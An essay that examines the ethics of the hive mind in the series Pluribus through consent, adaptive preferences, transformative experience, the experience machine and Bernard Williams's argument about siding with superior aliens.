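Astronomers detect a repeating radio signal, sent from 600 light-years away according to Pajiba's *What Is Vince Gilligan's Pluribus About*. The signal encodes the genetic sequence of a virus. Scientists make the virus and test it on rats, and a rat bites one of them. The infected work together to infect everyone else, eventually spraying the virus from planes. The virus fuses their minds into one, which has everybody's memories and is always content. SF Encyclopedia's *Pluribus* puts the deaths in this "Joining" at 886 million, roughly one person in nine. Thirteen people are immune, including Carol Sturka, a bad-tempered romantic novelist in Albuquerque whose wife, Helen, is among the dead.

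The joined won't kill an animal or a plant, or even pick fruit that hasn't fallen. They add protein from human corpses to their diet but still face starvation within about ten years. They can't lie, but they can refuse to answer, and they can act out roles. They grant almost any request from the immune. When Carol sarcastically asks for a hand grenade, they bring her a live one.

They want to convert the immune too. Briefly's *The Psychology of the Hive in "Pluribus"* describes this as a "biological imperative", which also drives them to build a giant antenna and send the signal on to another planet. To convert an immune person, they must tailor the virus using that person's stem cells, which they won't extract without consent. Carol refuses. She has already drugged Zosia, the woman the joined usually use to speak to her, to find out whether the Joining can be undone, and everyone else in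 Albuquerque has left to get away from her. After more than a month alone, she begs them to come back. Zosia returns and becomes her lover.

Zosia eventually admits that the joined are getting Carol's stem cells from eggs she froze years earlier. *Vince Gilligan Decodes The 'Explosive' PLURIBUS Finale* calls the eggs a workaround for the consent they needed. Pajiba's *The Pluribus Finale and the Frustratingly Slow Genius of Vince Gilligan* dismisses their promise not to act against Carol's will as "carefully worded evasion". The consent rule seems to have barred them from putting a needle in her, but not from altering her mind with the virus. Carol goes home with an atom bomb that the joined gave her because she asked for it.

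The first season doesn't settle why anyone sent the signal or whether the Joining can be reversed. Filming of the second season had begun by 2 November 2026 (Franklin, 2026, *"Pluribus" Season 2 Filming Gets Underway*), but viewers might have to wait until 2028 to see it (Begeek, 2026, *Pluribus saison 2 démarre son tournage, mais le retour pourrait attendre 2028*).

### Are the joined better off?

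WritersMosaic quotes Gilligan as wanting to give people "the opportunity to argue over it", and critics have done so. *In Defense of the Hive Mind* (2026), a Foreign Policy column, suggests that joining "might actually be leveling up", and that our instinct to resist may resemble a luddite's fear of a machine he doesn't understand. In *In Pluribus, Enlightenment Mostly Sucks*, Michaelson notes that the joined live by Buddhist precepts, since they don't lie, don't harm living things and try to end suffering. He found them creepy but sometimes envied them.

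In The Hastings Center's *The Benign Zombies of Pluribus*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno asks whether ending war, racism and sexism is worth the loss of personal uniqueness. He adds that Schopenhauer and some Eastern philosophies regard our failure to see that we are all one as a tragic delusion; if they are right, the virus has cured people of it.

Other critics doubt that the joined are happy. For the philosopher Slavoj Žižek (2026), in *Pluribus: The Power of Division*, the most depressing scene is the one where hundreds of them sleep side by side on flat cushions in a sports hall. He thinks they used to be a community and are now a single lonely individual, enslaved to a purpose that the senders of the virus chose. The University Times' *The Philosophy of Pluribus* (2026) quotes David Hume's remark that a man whom even the sun obeyed would be miserable without one other person to share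 his happiness. The article applies this to Carol, but it may fit the hive mind even better, because the hive mind will have nobody else to talk to once it has converted the last immune person.

In *On Pluribus, You're Going To Miss Carol When She's Gone*, Kelly Connolly asks whether the joined even believe the world is better off. She points to Kusimayu, a Peruvian teenager who is immune but agrees to join her family. The joined villagers, who have kept up the village's way of life for her benefit, sing to her in Quechua until the virus takes hold. Then they stop singing, and all of them, Kusimayu included, turn the animals loose and abandon the village.

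The joined can't lie, and they say they are blissful and want Carol to share it. If we take them at their word, they are neither secretly miserable nor pretending to care, so Kusimayu's case is not a simple one of harm or fraud.

### The argument from later approval

A defender of the Joining could argue that wronging someone means giving them grounds for complaint. The people of Albuquerque have none, because they are glad it happened and wouldn't go back. Nobody else is entitled to complain for them. So they were not wronged.

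We accept something like this in ordinary life. Gerald Dworkin described a parent's control over a child as a kind of wager that the child will later see that it was wise. A depressed man whom police drag from a ledge may thank them ten years later, and most of us think his thanks count in favor of what they did.

But the argument doesn't cover everyone. Carol doesn't approve of what happened, and Helen and the other 886 million dead can't. Even people who are glad of what happened can still have been wronged. If the police arrest a woman on evidence they know is false, and she meets her future husband in the waiting room, she may be very glad she was there, but she can still sue the police.

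It is also unclear whether the person who approves of the change is the person who was changed. Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memory, intention and character, and that this comes in degrees. Kusimayu's memories survive the Joining, but every other joined body now has them too, just as Zosia has Helen's. Her attachments seem to have gone, since she walks away from animals she had lovingly raised. If too little of her is left, the gladness is somebody else's and can't excuse what the virus did to her.

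On the least charitable view, the joined are no longer separate people, and a single contented mind has replaced some seven billion of them. The defender then has one grateful witness instead of seven billion, and that witness didn't exist before the Joining. On a more charitable view, each person survives as part of something larger, as someone might survive a religious conversion that changed nearly everything about them. The first season gives some support to both views, so the rest of the argument assumes that the people survive.

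### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fox in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) to criticise utilitarians who measure a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing when someone fences off the vine, because he doesn't want the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. A ruler who relied on this measure could make a policy score better by closing off options and waiting for people to stop wanting them.

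Elster didn't think every such change was suspect. A Stoic may deliberately train himself to want less, and someone who moves from the country to a city may come to prefer it after trying both. To tell learning from mere adjustment, he suggested reopening the option. The fox will probably find the grapes sweet again if somebody brings a ladder, but the person who learned to prefer the city will stay there even when a country cottage becomes available.

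Nobody has run this test on the joined. When Carol tries to get the answer from the drugged Zosia, a crowd gathers and chants "Please, Carol" until Zosia's heart stops. The joined are also in a worse position than the fox, who at least changed his own mind in response to a fact about the grapes. The virus changes people directly, which is closer to what Elster called manipulation.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes real cases of adaptation in India. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, she met women who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this, because they knew no other way to live. After it did, they were much less content, and petitioned local officials for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

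A defender of the Joining might reply that the programme changed the women's preferences too, and only in the direction Nussbaum favoured. But the women could check what the organisers told them, for instance by noticing whether their children fell ill less often with clean water, and they could have sent the organisers away. Nussbaum also rests her case on a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, rather than on how the women felt afterwards. The list includes being well nourished and planning one's own life, and the joined do badly on both.

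Calling a preference adaptive has its own danger, because it gives outsiders a reason to ignore anyone who seems content with less. The joined could call Carol's wish to stay separate adaptive. She was unhappy before the virus, and a person who has been lonely for most of her life might well decide that company doesn't matter much.

### Everyone who became a vampire loves it

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. The change would be quick, painless and permanent. All your friends have done it. They say that it's marvellous, that life has a meaning it never had, and that they can't explain it to a mere human.

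Paul calls this kind of choice transformative because it would both teach you something you can't learn any other way and change what you care about. You can't imagine your life as a vampire well enough to say how good it would be for you. You also can't simply trust your friends, because they would say the same thing whether they had discovered something wonderful or the bite made anyone love being a vampire.

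The main objection to the argument from later approval is that people's gladness is no evidence that a process was good if it would have made them glad either way. By contrast, gladness is evidence when it is more likely after a good outcome than a bad one. Suppose surgeons operate on a woman without asking her. If the operation was good for her, there is a 90 per cent chance that she will later be glad of it, and if it was bad for her, a 20 per cent chance. Someone who thought good and bad equally likely, and then heard that she was glad, should put the chance that the operation was good at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent.

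The virus makes everyone glad whether or not the Joining wronged them. If you began undecided, the calculation becomes 1 ÷ (1 + 1), so their gladness leaves you at 50 per cent. Asking seven billion people adds nothing to asking one, because the virus produced all their answers.

The joined seem to approve of nearly everything, and they are serene even about a diet that will starve them. When Carol asks one of them how her novels compare with Shakespeare, he answers, "Equally wonderful". The New Republic's *In "Pluribus," Groupthink Spells the End of Art* describes this as both a utopia of acceptance and a world without critics. Such uniform approval is also a reason to discount their opinion of the Joining, because people who rate *Bloodsong of Wycaro* as highly as Shakespeare are unlikely to notice if their own lives have got worse.

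The objection removes one argument for the Joining, but it doesn't show that the Joining is bad. To judge that, we still have to weigh the peace, the deaths and the lost cultures for ourselves.

### Our own attachments have a history too

The joined could raise the same objection against Carol. Her ancestors evolved to feel pain because it kept them alive long enough to have children, and they would have done so even if pain made their lives hardly worth living. She grew up among people who had never had an alternative and told one another that suffering builds character. If separate minds were a disaster for us, we would probably have become attached to them anyway. By the objector's rule, our fondness for ordinary human life is no evidence that it is good.

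The best reply available to a helper that has altered people is that our own views also have causes, and much of this reply is right. The Superhappies could use it against humans who defend pain. It means we can't dismiss the testimony of the joined as the product of a virus while ignoring what produced our own.

But the two processes differ in how much disagreement they allow. Evolution and upbringing have produced some people who hate being separate and others who treasure it. Even the thirteen immune people differ: Koumba Diabaté lives like a film star in Las Vegas and gets on well with the joined, Kusimayu wants to join, and a Colombian called Manousos would rather cross a jungle on foot than accept a lift from them. Some of these people presumably have reasons for their views and could change their minds if they heard better ones. So when humans with very different lives agree on something,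 their agreement is at least weak evidence that they are right. Agreement among the joined provides no such evidence, because the virus leaves none of them able to disagree.

Converting everyone would also remove the only people who could disagree. A helper unsure whether the converted or the unconverted were biased would want to keep some of each. This argument doesn't show that staying separate is better, and the joined could fairly reply that it would have justified converting half of humanity.

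### The reversal test

In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for this kind of bias while writing about whether to raise human intelligence. If someone thinks raising it would be bad, the test is to ask them whether lowering it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that our current level is about the best possible. They may have a reason, but if they can't give one, we should suspect they just prefer what they are used to.

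Pain is a fairly easy case. Hardly anyone wants a toothache to hurt twice as much, so a person who also opposes making it hurt less has to explain why evolution got the amount right. Pain warns us of injury, but evolution set its level before there were dentists. The test therefore supports reducing pain, which is why most people accept anaesthetics. It doesn't support eliminating pain, because the best amount could be well below ours and still above zero.

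In the case of the Joining, we can vary how much of one another's minds we share. Very few people would like to share less, for example by losing the ability to read faces, so anyone who thinks sharing somewhat more would be bad needs to explain why. Bostrom and Ord accept several kinds of reason. Making the change may do great harm, and the Joining killed 886 million people. The change may carry risks that nobody can estimate. Or it may be bad for the particular people who exist now, if it replaces them with others. This last reason applies to complete fusion, but hardly to a device that let couples feel each other's moods.

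They also offer a second version, the double reversal test. Imagine that a disease is slowly dulling everyone's sense of what other people feel. Doctors make up for the loss with an implant that picks up strong emotions from anyone nearby. Then the disease dies out and people's natural sense returns, so with the implant they are now closer to one another than humans have ever been. Should they have it removed? Anyone who says no seems to have had a reason to want the implant even without the disease.

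But people who have lived with the implant for years will have adjusted to it, so their reluctance to give it up may also be a preference for the familiar. The double test is better at exposing a bias than at finding the right amount of closeness. Neither version of the test addresses who may impose a change. Someone could conclude that more sharing would be good for us and still object to anyone imposing it by spraying us from a plane.

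### Would happiness be enough?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick gave three reasons why most people would refuse to spend their lives floating in a tank, connected to his experience machine. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone in a tank is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a reality that people didn't make.

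Earp (2025), in *Should we be afraid of consensus*, uses Nozick's experience machine to argue against the hive mind. He argues that happiness should be a side effect of living well, and that someone who happily watched Instagram clips all day would be missing something. The comparison is unfair to the joined in one way, because they don't live in an illusion. They look after the immune, build an antenna and probably know more about the world than any human ever has, so Nozick's first and third objections mostly don't apply to them. His second objection still does, since it is hard to say what kind of person any one of them is.

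Nozick also imagined a transformation machine that would turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be. He thought we would still want to live our lives ourselves. The virus offers less than this, because whoever designed the signal chose the new character and gave everyone the same one.

All of this depends on people refusing the machine for the reasons Nozick gave. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the story. He asked American undergraduates, about two dozen for each version, to imagine a stranger coming to the door and telling them they have been in an experience machine all along, by mistake. They can stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to their real life. Some students learned only that their real life was not at all like the one they knew. Others learned that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were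 multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

| What the students learned about their real life | Stay in the machine | Go back to reality |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it is different | 46% | 54% |
| A prisoner | 87% | 13% |
| A multimillionaire artist | 50% | 50% |

If people cared above all about reality, most of those in the first and third groups should have left. About half stayed. De Brigard attributed this to a bias towards the status quo, meaning that people dislike giving up the life they have, whether or not it is real. The groups were small, and bias isn't the only explanation. A student might also stay to keep the mother and friends she knows, even if they are simulated, and love for particular people isn't obviously a mistake.

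Dan Weijers tried to remove these complications in a 2014 study. When he gave students something close to Nozick's original story, 84 per cent chose reality, but some of them gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as that the machine might break down. Weijers asked other students to advise a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half much more. He told them to ignore the effects on the stranger's family and on society, and to consider only which life would be best for him from now on. Of these students, 55 per cent recommended the machine.

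Weijers concluded that the fairer version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to well-being. The result weakens Carol's position a little, because part of anyone's horror at the Joining may be a dislike of losing what is familiar. But 45 per cent of the students still recommended reality to a stranger who would enjoy it less, which a preference for the familiar can't easily explain.

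Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that people were more willing to take a pill for pleasant experiences than to enter Nozick's experience machine, and more willing still to take a pill that helped them function better. The virus is more like a pill than the machine, so comparing it to the machine probably makes it sound worse than it is. But in all these studies people were choosing for themselves, so the results don't show whether one person may secretly give another the pill.

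### What consent beforehand would add

Kusimayu agreed to join, unlike anyone in Albuquerque. If she understood what she was agreeing to, the joined didn't override her, and she chose the risk for herself. Her consent wouldn't make the Joining good for her, since people can consent to things that harm them. But she gave it before the virus changed her, so the virus can't have produced it, and it therefore counts for more than any later gratitude.

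On Paul's account, nobody could be fully informed about a choice like this, because you can't know what it is like to be joined until you are. The same is true of having a first child, and people do that without wronging themselves. Paul suggests asking whether you want to discover what the new life is like, instead of trying to predict how much you would enjoy it. Kusimayu could reasonably have decided that she wanted to find out. Only the person herself can make that decision, because her wanting to find out is part of the reason for going ahead.

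Before an operation, doctors explain what they will do, the risks, the alternatives and whether it can be undone. They don't require patients to know how it will feel. The joined could have told Kusimayu most of what a doctor would explain, including that the singing would stop, that nobody would look after the animals, and that food was running out. Connolly thinks she may have been misled about her family, though not about the bliss. If so, she consented to a life with her family in their village, which she didn't get. The joined could have misled her without lying, because the singing and shared meals were enough to make her expect that life.

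She also had very little to go back to, because the virus she was deciding whether to take had already made everyone she grew up with part of the joined. The Oankali gave human survivors a similar choice by making them infertile and then offering them part-Oankali children. A helper who wanted a freer answer would have to leave people a life worth staying in. The joined did this for Diabaté in Las Vegas, but they can hardly do it for a girl who misses her parents.

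Being able to undo the Joining would help most. A few volunteers could join for a month, come back with their memories, and describe it to the others once the effects had worn off. Some might crave the hive mind as an addict craves heroin, so even their reports would have to be treated with caution. But they could at least disagree with one another, and Kusimayu could have asked one of them whether she would still love her goat after joining.

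## If the aliens are wiser than we are, should we side with them?

Kusimayu joined the hive mind because she missed her family. Someone else might side with an alien power because its arguments convinced them. The British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined such people in a 2002 lecture at Princeton and called them collaborators. The published version, *The Human Prejudice*, defends humans' special concern for one another, and its closing pages test that concern against several kinds of alien. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams thought our ethical life too untidy for any systematic moral theory to capture. His main opponent in the lecture is Peter Singer, who uses the word "speciesism" for favouring a creature just because it is human, and thinks it is a prejudice like racism.

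### Four kinds of visitor

Williams points out that no other species on Earth can argue with us, so the only question about animals is how we should treat them. Aliens who had crossed space and lived by rules they understood could argue with us, and a human who thought only about how to treat them would badly underestimate the problem.

Hostile invaders, like those in the film *Independence Day*, are an easy case. They want to destroy us, so we defend ourselves. Aliens who bring help we can recognise as help are a fairly easy case too. Williams complains that films make both cases even simpler, because the nasty aliens are usually slimy or metallic and the nice ones furry or cute.

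Williams then imagines aliens who are kind but revolting. What seem to be their faces seethe with what look like worms. They just want to live with us, "rather closely". Some philosophers would remind us that the aliens' kindness, not their looks, matters morally. Williams asks what we would say if they also planned, quite gently, to make the world more disgusting by our standards, and we could never get used to it. He gives no verdict, but later suggests that two very different species might do best to sign a non-aggression pact and live apart.

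The next visitors are reasonably good-looking, benevolent, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that they need to run them, because too much pride in one's species or independence for one's culture ends in destruction. So they will painlessly remove our prejudices and as much of our culture as necessary. Williams asks whether opponents of speciesism would want us to join these aliens on principle, and not merely because we couldn't beat them.

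Finally, he imagines fair-minded, far-sighted aliens who know our history well. They understand that nobody can reform our prejudices, and that this part of the universe will never improve until someone removes us. Unlike the helpers in the earlier stories, who act for humanity's good, these aliens want the best outcome overall, which doesn't include us.

### From the cosmos to "Which side are you on?"

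Williams expects the managers' arrival to split humanity into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would organise under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". He thinks utilitarians would probably collaborate. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. There is no cosmic point of view from which humans matter or fail to matter. They matter to us.
2. Loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea that we already use, although we have never had to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth could appeal to a loyalty of its own.
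3. Some people reject this loyalty and accept only principles that any rational being could share. If the managers are right that tolerating our prejudices leads to injustice, these people must join them.
4. The same people may be unable to refuse the far-sighted aliens, because their reluctance to see humanity removed could be one more human prejudice.
5. Someone who still wants to refuse has to do so as a human being, out of loyalty to other humans.

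The lecture therefore comes down to one question, "Which side are you on?" Williams doesn't think there is a neutral judge who could settle the dispute between collaborators and resisters, so at some point a person has to take a side. He seems to expect that most of his listeners already have one.

Williams also warns about self-hatred. Some people hope to improve humanity until they can justify every part of its life "before a higher court". He thinks they will either deceive themselves that they have succeeded, or realise that they always fail and come to despise human beings. He finds plenty to loathe in humans himself, but not their sense of belonging together as a species. He offers no evidence for this psychological prediction, and many people try to be perfectly honest, fail, and don't hate themselves. But the warning does describe a real temptation for a collaborator, who would have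 to agree that the universe was better off without their own children.

### Does anyone need a cosmic point of view?

Williams traces the idea of cosmic importance back to the Renaissance, when nearly everyone assumed that humans had a definite place in the scheme of things. Even Luther, who thought humans were wretched, believed that their wretchedness mattered greatly to God. Williams thinks Bertrand Russell was similarly confused when he dwelt on how tiny and short-lived we are. If there is no cosmic point of view, our size and lifespan can't make us cosmically insignificant. So someone can rush to save people from a fire because humans matter more to the rescuer than cats do, without believing that humans matter more in absolute terms.

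Singer can agree with all this. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, asks why critics of speciesism would need a cosmic point of view. Singer judges as a human being that a pig's pain matters as much as a person's. Williams would ask why suffering or self-awareness should count and being human shouldn't. If the answer is that we care about suffering, we also care about being human. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016), a partial defence of Williams, concludes that neither side has a firmer foundation.

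That seems fair, though it helps the resisters less than they might hope. It means the managers can't claim to speak for the universe, but they don't need to, because they could appeal to things humans already care about, such as peace.

Williams also argues that complete impartiality would be a nightmare. Many utilitarians try to correct our biases by imagining an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Williams thinks that if we felt all the suffering in the world, even for a moment, and acted on it, we would annihilate the planet. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu reply that the observer would take in the world's happiness as well. Grau doubts this would be much comfort to anyone in such torment. He compares the case to Ivan Karamazov's question in Dostoevsky's novel, whether you would create a happy world if it required torturing one small child to death.

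Grau's reply only partly helps Williams. If an observer is in too much agony to think clearly, we shouldn't trust its judgment that the planet should be destroyed. And the far-sighted aliens could reach the same conclusion through calm calculation.

### Do we already have this loyalty?

The best evidence for species loyalty is how people behave. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are. Grau adds the philosopher Cora Diamond's example that we don't eat our dead, even though a corpse can't suffer or reason.

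There is also evidence on the other side. The teaching notes suggest that we wouldn't send as much help if we knew the person inside was in a permanent vegetative state, and Savulescu points out that doctors disconnect the feeding tubes of some patients with severe brain damage. Grau replies that disconnecting a tube doesn't clearly show that we place no value on the patient's life. Most of us probably care both that someone is human and about what they can experience, and Williams's argument needs only the first.

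Savulescu also objects that species is an arbitrary category, based on who can interbreed or on how their chromosomes are arranged. If we discovered that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon, we probably wouldn't mind much, so he thinks species can't be what matters to us. Grau answers that Williams means the everyday idea of a human being, which is far older than genetics, and that our silicon neighbours would still count as human. Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu.

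Grau's answer preserves the case for loyalty to humanity but leaves it unclear who counts as human. If silicon people count because they live as we do, aliens who settled among us might come to count as well. Williams assumes that humans and aliens couldn't merge by having children together, as human groups do, but Butler's Oankali do have children with humans. A resister in her trilogy has to decide whether to defend Lilith's part-Oankali son, Akin, as one of the people or treat him as part of the invasion.

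Even when everyone knows who belongs to a group, loyalty to it can support terrible things. The Babyeaters could rally to defend their way of life against humans who had come to save their children, and by Williams's reasoning they would be using an ethical idea just as we would. He could accept this, because he says people may argue about the merits of any group loyalty. But then the fact that we have a loyalty doesn't show that we ought to act on it.

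Loyalty isn't always a reason to side with the resisters, either. A woman may hide her brother's whisky because she is loyal to him. Similarly, someone who loves human beings might welcome the managers because their rule would end war. She would give up some human customs for the sake of the humans who have them. She couldn't justify siding with the far-sighted aliens this way, because they would leave no humans to benefit.

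### Can we keep species loyalty apart from racism?

Williams observes that racists and sexists have rarely thought that "he's black" or "she's a woman" was by itself a sufficient reason for treating someone worse. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character. People who favour humans don't usually add such claims, because "it's a human being" already seems to them to be a reason. Savulescu objects that this is an accident of history, since a racist could also say that race matters without giving a further reason. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have really worked, and that Williams admits the difference doesn't prove species loyalty innocent. Savulescu still has a point, because a racist would be hardly more just if he dropped the false claims and simply preferred his own race.

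Williams's better argument is that how "we" should treat "them" is the only question to ask about animals, but a white man who thinks it is the only question about black people is already prejudiced, because black people can speak for themselves. This difference disappears with aliens who can speak for themselves too. Williams also compares the resisters to Basques defending their culture, so his model for species loyalty is loyalty to an ethnic group. He acknowledges that such loyalties often come with lies, bullying and violence.

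Whether the resisters are like racists therefore depends on what they are prepared to do for their side. In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his doctoral supervisor, the philosopher Jeff McMahan suggests some limits. He says he has a much stronger reason to protect his own child than to protect a stranger, but his reason not to kill a stranger isn't much weaker than his reason not to kill his child. In the same way, belonging to the same species might give us extra reason to help a human, but it can't make it much less wrong to torment an animal with a similar mind. McMahan also thinks some ties matter more than others, and he puts shared species at the weak end, next to shared race and far from the tie between parent and child.

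His point about harm concerns people who eat meat, and it doesn't undermine most of the resisters' case. They want to protect humans, which is what special ties are supposed to justify. His point implies only that resisters would be wrong to torture alien prisoners or bomb alien nurseries. The weakness of the species tie is a bigger problem for them, because a weak tie can't justify imposing large burdens on others. A resister could answer that her children are human, and that she would fight for them without thinking about their species. But that wouldn't explain why she should also fight for strangers in another country.

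Diamond thinks that critics including Singer and McMahan have misunderstood Williams's lecture, which she connects with his wider criticisms of moral theory. The text supports her on at least one point. McMahan reads the lecture as a defence of eating meat and calls it a profound disappointment, but Williams describes concern for animals as part of a humane outlook and says that opponents of speciesism often have a point about particular policies. McMahan's reading is understandable, since Williams was always disparaging about vegetarians when McMahan knew him. McMahan's distinction between helping and harming is also a reasonable limit on any group loyalty, whatever Williams meant to defend.

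Bonnie Steinbock's *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* distinguishes our treatment of animals from racism without appealing to loyalty. She argues that we treat animals differently because they differ from us in ways that could be morally relevant. Cows, for example, can't benefit from education, whereas women can. This is a stronger answer to the charge of racism than Williams gives, but it would be risky to offer it to a species far more intelligent than we are, which could use it to justify treating us differently.

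### Nozick's superior beings

Nozick saw the risk in 1974. Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his book, describes a view he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, we may sacrifice an animal whenever others gain more than it loses, but we may not sacrifice a person for anyone else's benefit. Elsewhere in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he asks whether beings from another galaxy could stand to us as we are usually thought to stand to animals. He sets out three kinds of moral status:

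| Status | Whose benefit may justify sacrificing this being? |
|---|---|
| Top | Nobody's |
| Middle | Only that of beings higher on the scale |
| Bottom | That of beings at its own level or higher |

We tend to put animals at the bottom of the moral ranking and ourselves at the top. But if we were in the middle, we would have made almost exactly the same moral judgments so far, because we have never met anyone higher. The two views would lead to clearly different judgments only if we met superior beings.

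In Nozick's story, the visitors pass through all our stages of moral development in childhood and then, they say, through fourteen more. They can't explain the later stages to us, but they claim their maturity lets them see that it is permissible to sacrifice us to preserve their own higher capacities. Nozick doesn't say whether they are right. He remarks that later stages can be a decline, since a person also has to pass through earlier stages to become senile. He also asks whether one human may sacrifice another for the sake of these beings, a question that a human who sided with them would have to face.

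Williams remembers Nozick's point as an argument for vegetarianism: if we may eat animals because they are less intelligent than we are, then visitors who are that much more intelligent than we are may eat us. He thinks it works, at most, against one argument for eating meat. A meat-eater may care about how much an animal understands rather than how far below us it is. Suppose a cow scores 10 for understanding, a human 100 and an alien 1,000. The alien's score is ten times ours, and ours is ten times the cow's, so the alien may eat us if the ratio is what matters. But it may not eat us if the rule is that no creature scoring above 50 may be eaten.

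Someone who relies on a threshold has to explain why it falls where it does. Nozick tentatively suggests that what matters is the ability to shape one's life according to some overall idea of how to live, which he connects with having a meaningful life. Humans would still have this ability however brilliant the aliens were. But the aliens might say there is a higher threshold that we can't understand. Savulescu thinks moral status comes in degrees, and according to Grau, he accepts that this view gives cleverer people a stronger right to live.

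An account that bases moral worth on abilities also has trouble with humans who lack them. Kieran Setiya, in *Humanism* (2019), holds that being human is itself ethically relevant, and that this view respects the equal worth of people born with severe cognitive disabilities. It gives other humans a reason to treat them as equals, but an alien could ask why being human should matter to it.

Williams's main answer to Nozick is blunter. He thinks that if the visitors proposed to eat us, it would be crazy to debate their rights at all. He quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Max Stirner on being attacked by a tiger: "I defend against him not my right, but myself." This is good advice for someone under attack, but it is less useful for dealing with the managers, who aren't attacking anyone and would like to talk. It also doesn't settle whether a human the aliens have promised to spare should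 help them catch everyone else.

Singer writes in Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (2017) that pain is equally bad whatever the species or planet of the creature that feels it. This universal principle offers us some protection, since a hungry alien who accepted it couldn't dismiss our suffering just because we are primitive. It protects us less against what Nozick calls a utility monster, a creature that gains far more from each sacrifice than its victims lose.

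*Robert Nozick on Nonhuman Animals* (Milburn, 2017) discusses Nozick's later suggestion that members of any species may give one another more weight than they give outsiders. This would entitle humans to put humans first, but it would equally entitle the aliens to put aliens first. Humans who resisted the aliens on this basis couldn't complain that the aliens were biased.

### Must people with universal principles give in?

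In a 2009 reply that Grau quotes, Singer says we should reject tribal instincts and answer Williams's closing question with "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing humanity, but if there were none, he would side with the judge. Singer thus accepts the conclusion that Williams expected to put people off. Grau admires his candour, and doubts that argument alone will ever reconcile people whose sensibilities differ so much.

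Savulescu says we could resist out of self-interest, even if morality required us to give up our lives. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether someone with universal principles could resist on moral grounds.

People who believe in universal principles may still be able to side with humanity, because those principles don't have to be utilitarian. Someone might believe that every person, human or alien, has a right not to be killed for the benefit of others. This principle doesn't favor any species, and it forbids the far-sighted aliens from killing us. Williams would ask how she knows that it isn't another self-serving prejudice. She can't be certain, but she can point out that she would also apply it when it was inconvenient for humans, for example by refusing to exterminate an alien species that stood in our way. The aliens could reply that they are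 defending our future victims, and rights do allow people to defend others. That might justify using force against humans who commit injustices, but not killing innocent babies.

A resister could appeal to consent and hold that nobody may alter an adult's mind without permission, whatever species either of them belongs to. Williams argues that if the managers know that tolerating our prejudices leads to injustice, we should agree to let the prejudices go. But that wouldn't entitle the managers to remove them by force, any more than the dietitian may throw out your butter. The collaborators could volunteer for treatment without committing anyone else to it. Mill's principle would still let the managers stop people whose prejudices led them to harm others, but they could do that without altering anyone's mind.

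A resister can also doubt the forecast. The far-sighted aliens predict that humans will never improve, but they couldn't undo our removal if they turned out to be wrong. Suppose they could find out for certain by watching us for another century. If the harm we would do in that time counts as 1, and a human future in which we did improve is worth 1,000, removing us now is better only if p > 1,000 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the forecast is right. The aliens would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure. If our future were worth only 10, about 91 per cent would be enough.

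This doubt is a good reason to resist any real alien that made such a prediction. But it doesn't answer Williams, because in his story the aliens understand that we can't be reformed, so their prediction is true. Someone who resisted only because they doubted the prediction would have to give in once they knew it was true.

Williams's third and fourth steps are therefore too strong if they are meant to cover everyone who rejects species loyalty. They apply best to utilitarians. Williams himself says only that people with universal principles might agree with the far-sighted aliens, and he allows that shared principles might favour living apart.

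Species loyalty matters most when nobody's rights are at stake. Suppose some wise and honest aliens ask humanity to stop having children. Everyone now alive will have a long and happy life, and afterwards the aliens will fill the Earth with people kinder and cleverer than we are. They won't force anyone, and their forecast is sound. Savulescu writes that we might have reason to create such vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". Someone could still refuse because she wants there to be human beings, even if she didn't believe that the newcomers would be any worse.
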